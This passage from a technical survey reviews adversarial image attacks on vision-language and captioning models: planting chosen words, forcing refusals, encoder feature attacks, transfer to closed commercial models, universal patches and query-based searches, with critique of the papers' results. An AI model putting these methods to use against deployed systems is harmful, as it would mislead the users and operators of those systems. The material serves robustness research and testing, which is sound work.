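The rest of the answer often changed to fit the denial. Phi3's answer replaced the airplane with a drone in the sky, and LLaVA's replaced the train with a truck on a dirt road. DeepSeek-VL described the airplane picture as a distorted pattern on a blue surface, which suggests that the perturbation damaged more than the answer to one question.

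Another experiment tried to make models answer a question with a category label. In one example, all four models answered "Zoo" when asked how many plants were in the scene. With the perturbation capped at 4/255, 76.28% to 90.09% of these attacks were judged successful, but so were 33.33% to 42.94% of responses to unaltered pictures. The judge only checked whether the response fitted the task in the prompt, so these figures do not measure how often the chosen label appeared.

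VMA can also suppress a single token. A model stops writing when it outputs an end-of-sequence token, and Wang and colleagues tried to delay this token until the output reached 10,000 tokens. More than 70% of attempts succeeded with a perturbation cap of 4/255. This removal attack suppresses one token at thousands of positions, and it damages the text. In one example, DeepSeek-VL began with a normal description of a room and then kept repeating "1.1.1.1".

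### The argument that pictures are a weaker point than text

Wang and colleagues argue that pictures are easier to attack than prompts because pixel values are continuous. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient, but has to replace a word outright. To test this, they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms and, separately, added random noise to the picture. The noise changed the output probabilities more. However, synonyms are meant to preserve meaning, and the result depends on how much noise they added.

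They also offer a proof, which covers the first output token only. It compares certified radii. A certified radius R is a guarantee that no perturbation of size R or smaller can change the token. For pictures, the guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, in which the model processes many copies of the input with random noise of standard deviation σ, and the most frequent token wins. If that token has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, then

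R_image = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. For text, the noise imitates synonym replacement, and a parameter ω between 0 and 1 sets its scale:

R_text = the larger of ln(p_A / p_B) / (2ω) and −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ω

Wang and colleagues conclude that R_image is always smaller than R_text, but this does not hold for every value they allow. The full proof in their preprint restricts p_A to between 0.6 and 0.9 and p_B to between 0.1 and 0.4. With σ = 1, ω = 1, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, R_image is 0.253 and R_text is 0.223. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R_image is 1.28 and R_text is 1.61. The result therefore depends on the noise scales σ and ω. They assume perturbations of "the same level" without defining how the two scales correspond. They also derive part of the result by letting p_A approach 1 and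 p_B approach 0, which is outside the ranges they set.

The two radii also belong to different spaces, since R_text measures changes to word embeddings and the image radius measures changes to pixels. The proof connects them by assuming that the encoder is Lipschitz continuous, meaning the embedding changes by at most L times as much as the input, with L at least 1. It then treats embedding changes as generally larger than pixel changes, which does not follow because L only sets an upper limit. For example, an encoder that shrinks every change to a tenth of its size also meets the condition with L = 1, and its radius in pixels would be ten times its radius in the embedding space.

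Even a correct inequality between the two radii would be weak evidence of which input is easier to attack. Both radii use the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 8/255 gives an L1 norm of about 4,700, although the change is hard to see. A change of the same size to the embeddings of a short prompt could replace every word. A certified radius is also only a guarantee about the smoothed model, and the token may stay the same far beyond that radius.

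The theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion. VMA's results show that images are a weak point, but comparing them with text would require an equally strong attack on the prompt, with both changes limited so that people find them equally noticeable.

### How few positions steer the rest

An attacker often needs to force only the start of an answer. Wang and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions by forcing openings such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide". With pixel changes capped at 4/255, this worked on between 88.20% and 96.89% of 161 picture-question pairs. The models then generated their own reasons for refusing. When the prompt asked for *x* in an equation, Qwen2-VL replied that it needed the specific equation, even though the equation was in the picture.

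He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the positions with the most influence on the rest of a description. They ranked positions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −(sum over all tokens of p × ln p)

The entropy H is 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.06 if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. The attack changes the pixels to raise the entropy further at the chosen positions. It has no target word. An attempt succeeds if a language model rates the new caption as wrong compared with the original.

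He and colleagues tested three models on 1,000 MSCOCO pictures with a cap of 8/255. As a check, they took MIE, an earlier attack that raises entropy at every position, and restricted it to the top 20% of positions. The table also gives the drop in CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, so a larger drop means more damage.

| Model | Success, top 20% | Success, all positions | CIDEr drop, top 20% | CIDEr drop, all positions |
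|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.01% | 94.18% | 0.885 | 0.892 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 94.11% | 94.83% | 0.903 | 0.905 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.35% | 93.59% | 0.891 | 0.893 |

Using only 20% of the positions in the loss did almost as much damage as using all of them. He et al. claim that it does more, but using all positions did slightly more damage in every row here. The most probable token also changed more often at high-entropy positions than at the other 80%.

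The attack may also have changed words at the other positions, because the perturbation alters the image that the model uses at every step and the loss has no term to keep any word unchanged. Any perturbation that badly damages the image's features might spoil the whole caption, so a useful control would be to run the same attack on a random fifth of the positions.

The important positions also shift as the caption changes, which is why Show-and-Fool refreshes its input caption. In He and colleagues' attack, CIDEr dropped by 0.878 when they reselected the positions at every step, by 0.869 when they reselected them every 50 steps, and by 0.642 when they never reselected them. Reselecting at every step took 1,657 seconds, compared with 285 seconds for every 50 steps.

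Sampling made little difference to this attack because almost any wrong caption counts as a success. The CIDEr drop was 0.869 with greedy decoding and 0.848 with sampling at a temperature of 0.9 (temperatures below 1 favour the more probable tokens). Sampling would probably do much more harm to an attack that needs one exact word, as in the "ambulance" example.

The findings suggest a trade-off for an attacker who wants to replace only one word. High-entropy positions are easier to change because no single token is much more likely than the others. But if these positions also influence the text that follows, changing them is more likely to alter other words. When a word is split into several tokens, the later ones usually have low entropy, since few tokens can follow a first part such as "amb". An attacker who gets the first token into the text may therefore get the rest with little extra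 effort, provided that the word fits the sentence.

### Attacks on the encoder alone

An attack on the image encoder changes what the picture appears to show and leaves the choice of words to the decoder. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, present an untargeted attack of this kind, VT-Attack. It optimises the sum of three losses:

- The feature loss pushes each patch's features away from their original values.
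- The relation loss first groups similar patches of the original picture into clusters, then pushes each patch's features away from the centre of its cluster.
- The semantics loss reduces the similarity between the encoder's summary of the whole picture and the embedding of its caption.

The relation loss is included because features can move far from their original values yet stay close to their old cluster. The decoder could then still group patches by object.

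Wang, Cao and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation cap of 8/255 and had eight models caption them. They used CLIP to measure how well each caption matched the original picture. The models' average scores ranged from 30.44 to 32.61 for unaltered pictures and from 16.76 to 20.64 under attack. Random noise hardly changed the scores. In a manual check on the model Otter, 91.4% of captions were wrong under attack, compared with 8.9% with a small amount of noise. The attack also worked on 71.5% of general questions about the pictures.

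An attack changed LLaVA's caption for one picture from "a dog laying on the ground" to "a person holding a cellphone", but the attacker had not chosen the phone as a target. Different models gave unrelated answers for the same attacked picture, so the perturbation had removed the original content without replacing it with one clear alternative. LLaVA's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 1.716 to 4.505, which is roughly like going from two equally likely tokens at each step to four or five. Under sampling, the wrong caption would probably vary from run to run.

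In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini and colleagues give the attacker more control by using feature matching with a chosen target picture. They paired 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random targets and ran the attack for 50 steps on each pair. A small language model then compared one-sentence descriptions of the attacked picture and the target picture. An attempt succeeded if the two descriptions shared the same main idea, object or action.

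| Cap on pixel change (0 to 1 scale) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | FastVLM-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.2% | 41.15% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 20.9% | 47.12% | 27.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 | 25.0% | 45.91% | 29.5% | 1.6% |

Attacks that aimed only to make the description wrong succeeded between 93.0% and 99.8% of the time at every cap. Erasing the content of a picture is clearly much easier than replacing it with chosen content. These caps are large, since even the smallest allows pixel values to change by almost 13 out of 255, and the largest allows 51. Larger caps often brought little improvement, perhaps because 50 attack steps were too few to use them.

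The success rates of 1.6% to 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision may be no better than chance. About 120 of the 1,000 categories in the standard ImageNet set are dog breeds, so both pictures show a dog in roughly 1.4% of random pairs. The judge could count such a pair as a success without any attack. Measuring the success rate on unaltered pictures would show whether the attack does better than chance.

The criterion also accepts any wording with the right meaning. If the target picture shows an ambulance, the model might write "ambulance", "emergency vehicle" or "a white van with flashing lights", but an attacker who needs the word "ambulance" would succeed only with the first. An encoder attack can still produce an exact word if the model nearly always uses it for the target picture, which a tester can check by captioning the picture several times before the attack.

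The main advantage of the encoder attack is that it needs less computation, because the encoder has only 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while one through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. But Wang and colleagues reached success rates of 85% to 91% through the whole of Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the same family, and their tests on Phi3 show that results depend heavily on the optimiser. The failed run is therefore weak evidence that attacks through the decoder are impractical.

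A model that resists attacks through its encoder may still be vulnerable to attacks on its output tokens. Phi-3.5-Vision resisted nearly all targeted attacks through its encoder, whereas VMA succeeded in 78% to 96% of attempts on the related Phi3. The two studies used different model versions, perturbation limits and success criteria, so the size of the gap means little. Tests of whether an attacker can plant a particular word should still include an attack through the decoder and count exact matches in the finished text.

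## Whether the effect carries over to other models, prompts and images

An attacker computes a perturbation on a particular model, usually with one prompt and one picture. But the victim may run a different model, a user may ask a different question, or the attacker may want to reuse the perturbation on another picture. A website may also resize or compress the file before the model receives it. A perturbation can still work after one of these changes and fail after another, so a tester should measure the effect of each change separately.

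### Two early results that seem to conflict

Chen and colleagues called their perturbations highly transferable, but Xu and colleagues found almost no transfer between captioning models. Both teams tested whole captions.

Chen and colleagues took altered pictures that had produced the exact target caption on Show-and-Tell and gave them to Show-Attend-and-Tell. They counted a similar caption as a transfer, whereas Xu and colleagues counted only exact matches. In Chen and colleagues' test, Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions reached a BLEU-4 score of at most 0.245 against the target captions. The two models' captions for the same unaltered pictures scored only 0.352 against each other, so Chen and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to differences in phrasing.

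| | Chen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | similarity to the target caption | exact target caption |
| Result | BLEU-4 of 0.245 | 0% to 2.34% |
| Mean L2, as reported | 21.8 | 3.6 to 5.2 |
| Mean L2, pixels from −1 to 1 | 21.8 | 7.2 to 10.4 |
| Encoders | Inception-v3 in both models | Inception-v3 in Show-and-Tell, ResNet-101 in the other two |

On a common scale, Chen and colleagues' perturbations are two to three times as large, although the pixel scale makes them look four to six times as large.

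Even that difference explains little, because Chen and colleagues also tried much smaller perturbations. They varied the trade-off constant c and the margin:

| Margin | c | Mean L2 | BLEU-4 with the target | BLEU-4 with the victim's original caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.198 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.240 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 21.8 | 0.245 | 0.066 |

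The score was already 0.198 at a distortion of 4.5, which is lower than any distortion in Xu and colleagues' test. Raising the distortion from 11.0 to 21.8 added only 0.005.

The last column also shows roughly how unrelated captions score. After the strongest attack, Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions described different scenes from its original captions, and the two sets scored 0.066 against each other. A score of 0.245 is 63% of the way from 0.066 (unrelated) to 0.352 (the same picture). That is substantial transfer, but Chen and colleagues are generous in calling it "close" to the limit.

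The transfer rate depends more on the criterion for success than on the distortion. Suppose the victim model keeps each word of a ten-word target caption in place with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. The captions would look similar, but only 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% would match exactly. If two models wrote identical captions for only 5% of unaltered pictures, an exact transfer rate of 2.34% would be almost half the highest rate an attacker could reasonably expect. Neither team measured how often the models' captions for unaltered pictures were identical.

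However, the criterion is only part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues also counted how many words in the transferred captions matched the target at the same position. In five of the six pairings of surrogate and victim, their expectation maximisation attack matched between 17.8% and 21.1% of the words. In a different experiment in their main paper, 21.3% of the words matched even though the penalty on distortion was so high that the attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell hardly changed the pictures. Most captions start with "a" and share other common words, so some matches occur without an effective attack. The attack therefore probably had no useful effect on the victim in those five pairings.

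The exception was the transfer from Show-Attend-and-Tell to SCST, where 29.5% of the words matched. Both models use a ResNet-101 encoder and feed the picture's features to the decoder at every step. Chen and colleagues' two models also shared an encoder type, though fine-tuning had given the encoders different weights. Similar encoders are a likely reason for the better transfer in both studies. But they are not enough to ensure it, because the match fell to 21.1% when Xu and colleagues transferred attacks in the opposite direction, from SCST to Show-Attend-and-Tell.

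Chen and colleagues say their pictures also fooled a third model, NeuralTalk2. At a distortion of 38.0, they report a BLEU-4 of 0.440 "between the original and transferred adversarial captions". If "original" means the captions of the unaltered pictures, the attack changed NeuralTalk2's captions rather little. If it means the captions that the attack produced on Show-and-Tell, the two models' captions matched more closely than those of Show-and-Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell do on clean pictures, which would be surprising. The claim is hard to use without knowing which reading is correct.

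### What happens to a single word

Neither team measured how often one chosen word transfers from one captioning model to another. Chen and colleagues do print four examples of whole-caption transfer, from which a reader can check individual words:

| Target on Show-and-Tell | Caption from Show-Attend-and-Tell | Word to check | Present? | Same position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard | A man on a surfboard in the air | surfboard | yes | no, 10th to 5th |
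| A pizza sitting on top of a white plate | A white and white slice of pizza on a table | pizza | yes | no, 2nd to 7th |
| A cat laying in a sink in a bathroom | A cat is sitting in a bathroom sink | sink | yes | no, 6th to 8th |
| A black cat laying on top of a suitcase | A black and white cat sitting on a bed with a bag of luggage | suitcase | no | no |

The new scene carried over in all four cases and the word in three, but the word's position never did. Chen and colleagues chose these as examples of high transferability, so typical results would be worse. The closest thing to a measured rate comes from their test with pictures that fooled only the image classifier, where 22.4% to 34.5% of captions contained a word for the target label or one of its hypernyms.

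A meaning transfers to another model more easily than an exact word. The perturbation can move the victim model's image features towards "suitcase", but the decoder may still output "luggage" or "bag" if that word is more common in its training captions. The decoder may also build the sentence differently, so that the same word appears in a different position. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for whole captions: different systems have very different distributions of captions, even for unaltered pictures.

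Transfer also depends on how far the target word leads on the surrogate. Suppose "suitcase" trails "bench" by 4 logits on both models. The attacker raises it by 5 on the surrogate, so it leads by 1. If the perturbation is only 60% as effective on the victim, it raises "suitcase" by 3 there, and the word still trails by 1. If the attacker instead requires a lead of 10 on the surrogate, the perturbation has to raise the word by 14. It then raises the word by 8.4 on the victim, enough for a lead of 4.4. This is why Chen and colleagues increased the required lead, or margin, for their transfer tests, although a higher margin usually requires more distortion.

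Attacks are also harder to transfer between current models because these models split words into tokens in different ways. An attacker who optimises "amb" followed by "ulance" on the surrogate model has no direct control over a victim model that starts the word with "ambul". The victim model can still produce "ambulance", but only if its own image features and preceding text make that word likely.

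### Spoiling captions on an unseen model

It is easier to make an unseen model write a wrong caption than a chosen one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, trained a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a perturbation for it. The training used Show-Attend-and-Tell as the surrogate and 6,000 pictures from the Flickr8k dataset. Its loss had three parts:

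- One part pushed the image features away from their original values.
- Another reduced the match between the altered picture and its correct caption, using two further encoders that compare pictures with text.
- The third pushed the model's output away from the correct caption.

Wu and colleagues then tested the perturbations on models that the attack had not used, with pixel changes capped at 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows the results for one of these models, an SCST model with the Up-Down architecture. A lower CIDEr score means a more effective attack.

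| Change to the picture | CIDEr | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.172 | – |
| Random noise | 1.155 | 1% |
| I-FGSM, many small gradient steps | 0.942 | 20% |
| Show-and-Fool | 0.887 | 24% |
| FGSM, a single gradient step | 0.878 | 25% |
| Trained network of Wu and colleagues | 0.735 | 37% |

The single-step attack did more damage than its many-step version, although repeated steps normally work better on the surrogate. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. An attack that optimises one picture for a long time exploits details of the surrogate that other models don't share, whereas their network had to find patterns that work on thousands of pictures. Their network is also faster, taking half a second per picture compared with 44 seconds for Show-and-Fool.

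How well attacks transfer depends heavily on the cap on pixel changes. On a copy of Show-Attend-and-Tell that Wu and colleagues had trained on different data, the CIDEr score fell by 9% at a cap of 8, 48% at 16 and 90% at 32. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also note in *VEAttack* that attacks through surrogate models typically need large perturbations. Transfer rates at 16/255 or more are therefore poor evidence of whether attacks transfer when the changes are too small to notice.

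Wu and colleagues also fooled a commercial Tencent service that writes captions in Chinese. The service described a puppy on grass as a man on a path in the woods. This is a single example, and the researchers had not chosen the man as a target, but it shows that a wrong meaning can carry over into another language.

### Planting a meaning in vision-language models

Recent attacks try to make an unseen vision-language model describe a chosen scene, but this is generally difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that optimised images transferred poorly across more than 40 vision-language models, and Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, say that existing attacks often fail to transfer well or leave visible traces. The more successful methods match image features instead of output tokens.

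One of these is the method of Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*. It needs a CLIP model as the surrogate and a sentence that describes the chosen scene:

1. A text-to-image model generates several pictures of the sentence.
2. The attacker keeps the five whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the sentence and gives the closest ones more weight.
3. The attacker perturbs the original picture until its embedding is close to those of the five pictures and of the sentence.
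4. During the same optimisation, the attacker also matches features from earlier layers of the encoder.

Using several pictures makes the target less dependent on one example. A single photo of a kite in a park also has a particular sky, camera angle and kite colour, and a perturbation that copies these details may not move another encoder's output towards "kite". Matching earlier layers is similarly meant to reduce dependence on the final layer, which may have quirks that other encoders don't share.

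Wang, Luo and colleagues paired 1,000 ImageNet images with random MSCOCO captions and asked each attacked model "What is the content of the image?" GPT-4 judged whether the answer matched the meaning of the paired caption. With pixel changes capped at 8/255, the attack succeeded in 73.4% of attempts against LLaVA-NeXT and in 89.4% to 96.4% against five other open models.

Shared encoders may explain part of this success. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of encoder, and their rates were nearly identical, at 94.7%, 95.7% and 95.6%. The attack's settings also list surrogates of the same sizes as the encoders in these victims and in LLaVA. If surrogate and victim have the same encoder, the perturbation only has to work with a different decoder. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, describe the vision encoder as standardised and often shared between models, and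 their attack relies on this. A tester should therefore check which encoder the system uses before treating a result as transfer to an unknown model.

Closed commercial models are a harder test because their encoders are secret. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested their attack on 100 picture-caption pairs, using three CLIP encoders together as surrogates. Their main baseline, M-Attack, randomly crops and resizes the picture during the optimisation.

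| Cap | Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | M-Attack | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 8/255 | SGHA-Attack | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 16/255 | M-Attack | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| 16/255 | SGHA-Attack | 79% | 67% | 26% |

The rates rise steeply with the cap, although part of the increase may come from using 300 optimisation steps at 16/255 and 100 at 8/255. The 26% for Claude 3.5 is based on only 100 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 18% and 35%. But the models rank in the same order for both attacks at both caps.

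*VCP-Attack*, by Zhao, Du and colleagues, uses positive and negative examples to move a picture's features towards those of the target and away from those of the original. Its average success rate on seven open models was 94.2% with eight surrogate encoders and 87.6% with four. The attack also transferred to newer closed models, averaging 75.3% on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 55.8% for M-Attack.

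The judge in these tests answered an easier question than GPT-4 did in the tests of SGHA-Attack. The judge, a language model, received the victim's caption and two options, such as "zebra" and "cockatoo", and chose the one closer to the caption. It answered twice, with the options swapped, and an attempt succeeded if it chose the target both times. A caption that mentions neither animal can therefore count as a success if it sounds slightly more like the target. This makes the 75.3% not comparable with the rates in the table, and even less comparable with a rate for producing an exact word.

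Wang, Luo and colleagues print examples of how the wording changes. For the target "A man flies his kite in a grassy park", Gemini 2.0 described a person launching a kite in a grassy field, which kept "kite" and "grassy" but not "man", "flies" or "park". When the target was a baseball player about to throw a pitch, GPT-4o wrote "baseball player" and "pitching" but not "throw" or "pitch". Claude 3.5 wrote "cat", "sitting" and "window" as intended, but it also called the picture a "glitchy digital rendering", so the perturbation was visible to the model.

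All three answers count as successes if they are judged by meaning. An attacker who needs a particular noun has a good chance of getting it if that noun is the usual name of the main object, such as "kite" or "cat". The chance is lower for a word with common alternatives, such as "man" or "park". If the victim model writes "park" for only 30% of real pictures of parks, a perturbation that imitates such a picture will probably not produce the word much more often.

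These attacks also replace the whole scene. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods cannot precisely change specific concepts in a picture. It attributes this to the patch features that attackers usually target, which contain information from the rest of the picture because the encoder's self-attention layers mix it in. Nie and colleagues instead target the value features, which are computed within the attention layers and which they consider better separated. This is close to the goal of replacing one word and keeping the rest, but the attack changes concepts rather than tokens.

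### Other prompts

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models* that existing attacks easily overfit to one model or prompt and become ineffective with another.

For example, suppose a perturbation gives "ambulance" a probability of 0.9 after "Please describe the image", 0.2 after "What vehicle is this?" and 0.1 after "Write a caption". An attacker who optimises for the first prompt alone has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and little left to improve. The average loss over the three prompts is 1.34, so an attacker who minimises this average keeps changing the image until the word is likely after all three.

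Training on several prompts helps, but an attacker can't list every question that a user might ask. CroPA, a method from *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024), makes the training prompts harder instead. It adds a change η to the prompt's embedding (the numbers that represent its text in the model) and sets up a contest between the two changes:

minimise over δ, maximise over η: −ln p(target | prompt + η, I + δ)

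The update to the prompt perturbation η makes the target less likely, and the update to the picture makes it likely again. The attacker repeats both updates many times, then discards η and keeps the picture. An image perturbation that still produces the target under the worst η found in training should also work with many ordinary prompts. This isn't guaranteed, because the search for η starts from the training prompts and may never get close to an unusual one.

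Attacks through the encoder avoid the problem differently. They don't use a prompt, so the altered features are the same whatever the user asks. If the features represent an ambulance, the model can answer questions about the ambulance's colour or purpose. SGHA-Attack is of this type, but Wang, Luo and colleagues asked only one question in their tests, so their rates are not direct evidence that it works with other prompts.

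A fair test uses prompts that the attacker didn't optimise on, and separates rewordings of the original prompt from prompts that set a different task. If the attack carries over, a rewording such as "Describe this photo" should still produce the target word. For a different task, such as "How many people are there?", the word may not fit any sensible answer, in which case its absence is weak evidence of robustness. A better test for these prompts is whether the answer is consistent with the false description.

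The success rate for each prompt is also more informative than the average. If an attack works on 95% of pictures with each of nine prompts and on 5% with the tenth, the average is 86%, even though the attack rarely works against a user with the tenth prompt.

### Other images

A universal perturbation is one that works when an attacker adds it to many different pictures. *CaptionFool* describes such an attack on BLIP, a captioning model with a transformer for both the encoder and the decoder. The attacker has white-box access and replaces the content of a few patches:

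1. The attacker runs a small set of Flickr pictures through the model and finds the patches that get the most attention in each.
2. The positions that occur most often across the set become the positions for the attack on every picture.
3. The attacker optimises the pixels at those positions to make the target caption likely, averaged over the set. A small extra term, with a weight of 0.005, works on the attention.

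The input of 384 by 384 pixels contains 24 × 24 = 576 patches, so the paper's figure of 577 probably includes the summary token that this type of encoder adds. Seven patches are only 1.2% of the picture, but the attack isn't limited to small changes in their pixels. A person can therefore see seven squares of noise, whereas the changes that Show-and-Fool makes are faint.

The test used 50 MSCOCO images that were not used in the optimisation. The table shows results for some of the eleven ordinary words and the average over all eleven.

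| Word | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| bottle | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| balloon | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| dough | 24% | 80% | 86% |
| wires | 10% | 86% | 94% |
| eschew | 34% | 62% | 94% |
| Average of all eleven | 46% | 83% | 94% |

The averages here come from the results for individual words. The paper instead gives 52% and 84% for three and five patches, so its averages contain an error. With seven patches, two lists of offensive words averaged 95% and 96%, hence the range of 94–96%.

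The claim that the attack can produce "arbitrary target captions" goes beyond these tests, which are a better test of single words than of whole captions. Every target caption was "a picture of a" followed by the chosen word or term. BLIP's published captioning code also starts each caption from the prompt "a picture of", so the attack had to force little more than the word itself.

Parekh doesn't define success. One printed example, "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", contains the target word but isn't the target caption, so the success rates probably count any caption that contains the word. If so, the attack can leave other parts of a caption unchanged, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

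The paper also says the ordinary words don't occur in the MSCOCO training captions. This can't be true of all of them, because Show-and-Tell, which was trained on MSCOCO, generated captions about cake in Chen and colleagues' experiments. "Eschew" is a better example of an unusual word. It isn't a noun, yet the attack produced it for 47 of the 50 pictures. Seven patches were apparently enough to override the model's usual output, at least for this template.

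With only 50 pictures, the 94% rate has a margin of error that runs from about 84% to 98%. It is still convincing evidence that one set of patches can work on many pictures. The CAPatch results support this, since a single printed or pasted patch kept people out of the captions for thousands of pictures. But *CaptionFool* tests only one captioning model, and Parekh lists transfer to newer models as an open question. A perturbation counts as universal if it works on every picture for the model the attacker used to compute it, even if it fails on other models.

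A tester who repeats the experiment should use pictures from a different source than the attacker's, as Parekh did, and count how often the word appears in captions of the same pictures without patches. Putting the seven patches at random positions would also help. If the rate stays high, the noise in the patches matters more than using attention to choose their positions.

### The same image after resizing or compression

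Most services shrink a picture to a fixed input size before passing it to the model, and many also save it as a JPEG, which discards fine detail to reduce file size. Either step can remove a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values.

If the service halves a picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, changes of +2 and −2 to two neighbours cancel out. If both pixels change by +2, their average also changes by +2. Perturbations with broad, smooth patterns therefore tend to survive this resizing better than those that vary from pixel to pixel.

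An attacker can prepare for this by applying random transformations during the optimisation, as CAPatch did for printed patches. M-Attack's random resizing and cropping has the same purpose. Zhao and colleagues also used random transformations for VCP-Attack, and measured how its average of 94.2% on open models changed when they transformed the finished pictures:

| Processing after the attack | Average success |
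|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| Resizing | 91.9% |
| Added random noise | 82.4% |
| JPEG compression | 78.0% |

Compression lowered the success rate the most, but nearly four in five attempts still succeeded. These rates measure how often the attack produced the chosen meaning, as scored by the two-option judge. Producing an exact word is probably less reliable, because weakening the perturbation slightly can make a synonym more likely than the chosen word.

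Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested SGHA-Attack after JPEG compression at quality 75 and after reducing the pictures to 4 bits per colour. They report that the chosen meaning survived more often than with earlier attacks. They attribute the sharp decline of one earlier method to its reliance on fine, high-frequency detail, an explanation that fits the two-pixel example.

To get a realistic result, a tester should upload the attacked file the same way a normal user would. Processing a copy locally is a reasonable substitute only if the size, resizing method and compression quality are the same.

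### Attacks by queries alone

If no perturbation transfers, an attacker can still try a query-based attack. One kind is the decision-based attack, in which the attacker sees only the finished text, with no probabilities or gradients. *Ask, Attend, Attack*, by Zeng and colleagues, describes a decision-based attack with three stages. The attacker chooses a target text with the intended meaning, finds the regions of the picture that matter most to the caption, and then uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for changes to those regions. Limiting the search this way matters because even a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values to choose.

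*AICAttack* (Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses attention to select the pixels and then changes their colours by differential evolution. This algorithm keeps a group of candidate perturbations. To make a new one, it takes three existing candidates a, b and c and computes

new candidate = a + F × (b − c)

If the changes to one colour value in the three candidates are 2, 5 and 1, and F is 0.5, the new change is 2 + 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 4. The attacker sends the new picture to the victim, scores the caption, and keeps the new candidate if it scores better than the one it would replace, so the attack needs no gradient.

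A single word is hard to target with such a search. If the score is 1 when "ambulance" appears in the caption and 0 otherwise, almost every early candidate scores 0, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. Scoring captions by their similarity to a whole target sentence helps. With "an ambulance on a street" as the target, "a truck on a street" scores higher than "a cake on a table", so the search can move from cake to truck and then to ambulance. Towards the end, the attacker can switch to scoring for the exact word. But many small changes to the pixels don't alter the caption, so even the similarity score often stays the same across many candidates.

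An attack that tests 40 candidates in each of 250 rounds must request 10,000 captions for one picture. At two seconds each, that takes about five and a half hours if the queries run one after another. Wang, Luo and colleagues consider query-based attacks on large vision-language models often impractical because of the delays and fees. If the service samples its answers, the search takes even longer, because the attacker needs several answers per candidate to tell a real improvement from chance.

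The two approaches can also be combined. At a cap of 16/255, SGHA-Attack made GPT-4o give a wrong description in 97% of cases but the intended one in only 79%. An attacker could start from the transferred picture and use queries only for the remaining cases, or to replace a synonym with the exact word. A test that allows no queries therefore understates what an attacker with an account on the service can do.

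## Changing one word of a caption in image-text retrieval

An attacker on a captioning model alters the image to change the caption the model produces. In retrieval, the attacker can also alter the text. If someone searches for "a dog runs on the beach" and malicious software replaces "dog" before the query reaches the model, the right image may no longer rank first. An attacker who writes captions for a searchable collection could likewise change a word in a caption to affect its ranking. Researchers also use the attack to measure how much a model's ranking depends on a single word.

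### Choosing the word and its substitute

Most of the studies choose the new word with BERT-Attack, a 2020 method for attacking language models. It works in three steps:

1. Mask each word of the caption in turn and measure how far the caption's embedding moves. The word with the largest effect is the one to replace.
2. Take the most likely words for that gap from a masked language model, which is a model that fills gaps in sentences.
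3. Put each candidate into the caption and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.

*Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) limits the attack to one token and ten candidates. A six-word caption then takes 16 extra runs of the text encoder, six to mask each word in turn and ten to try the candidates. Liu and colleagues skip the masking and try every substitute at every position, which always finds the best choice among the substitutes but takes more runs.

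Papers also define "furthest" differently. Zhang and colleagues maximise the distance between the new caption's embedding and the original caption's. Both Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues minimise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new caption and the picture. The second objective is closer to the attacker's aim, because a caption's embedding can move far from the original and stay just as close to the picture's.

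The table gives invented cosine similarities for a collection of three pictures. Masking shows that "dog" is the most important word, and the masked language model predicts "puppy", "horse" and "man" as replacements.

| Query | Dog on a beach | Horse on a beach | Man jogging by the sea | Place of the dog picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog runs on the beach | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1st |
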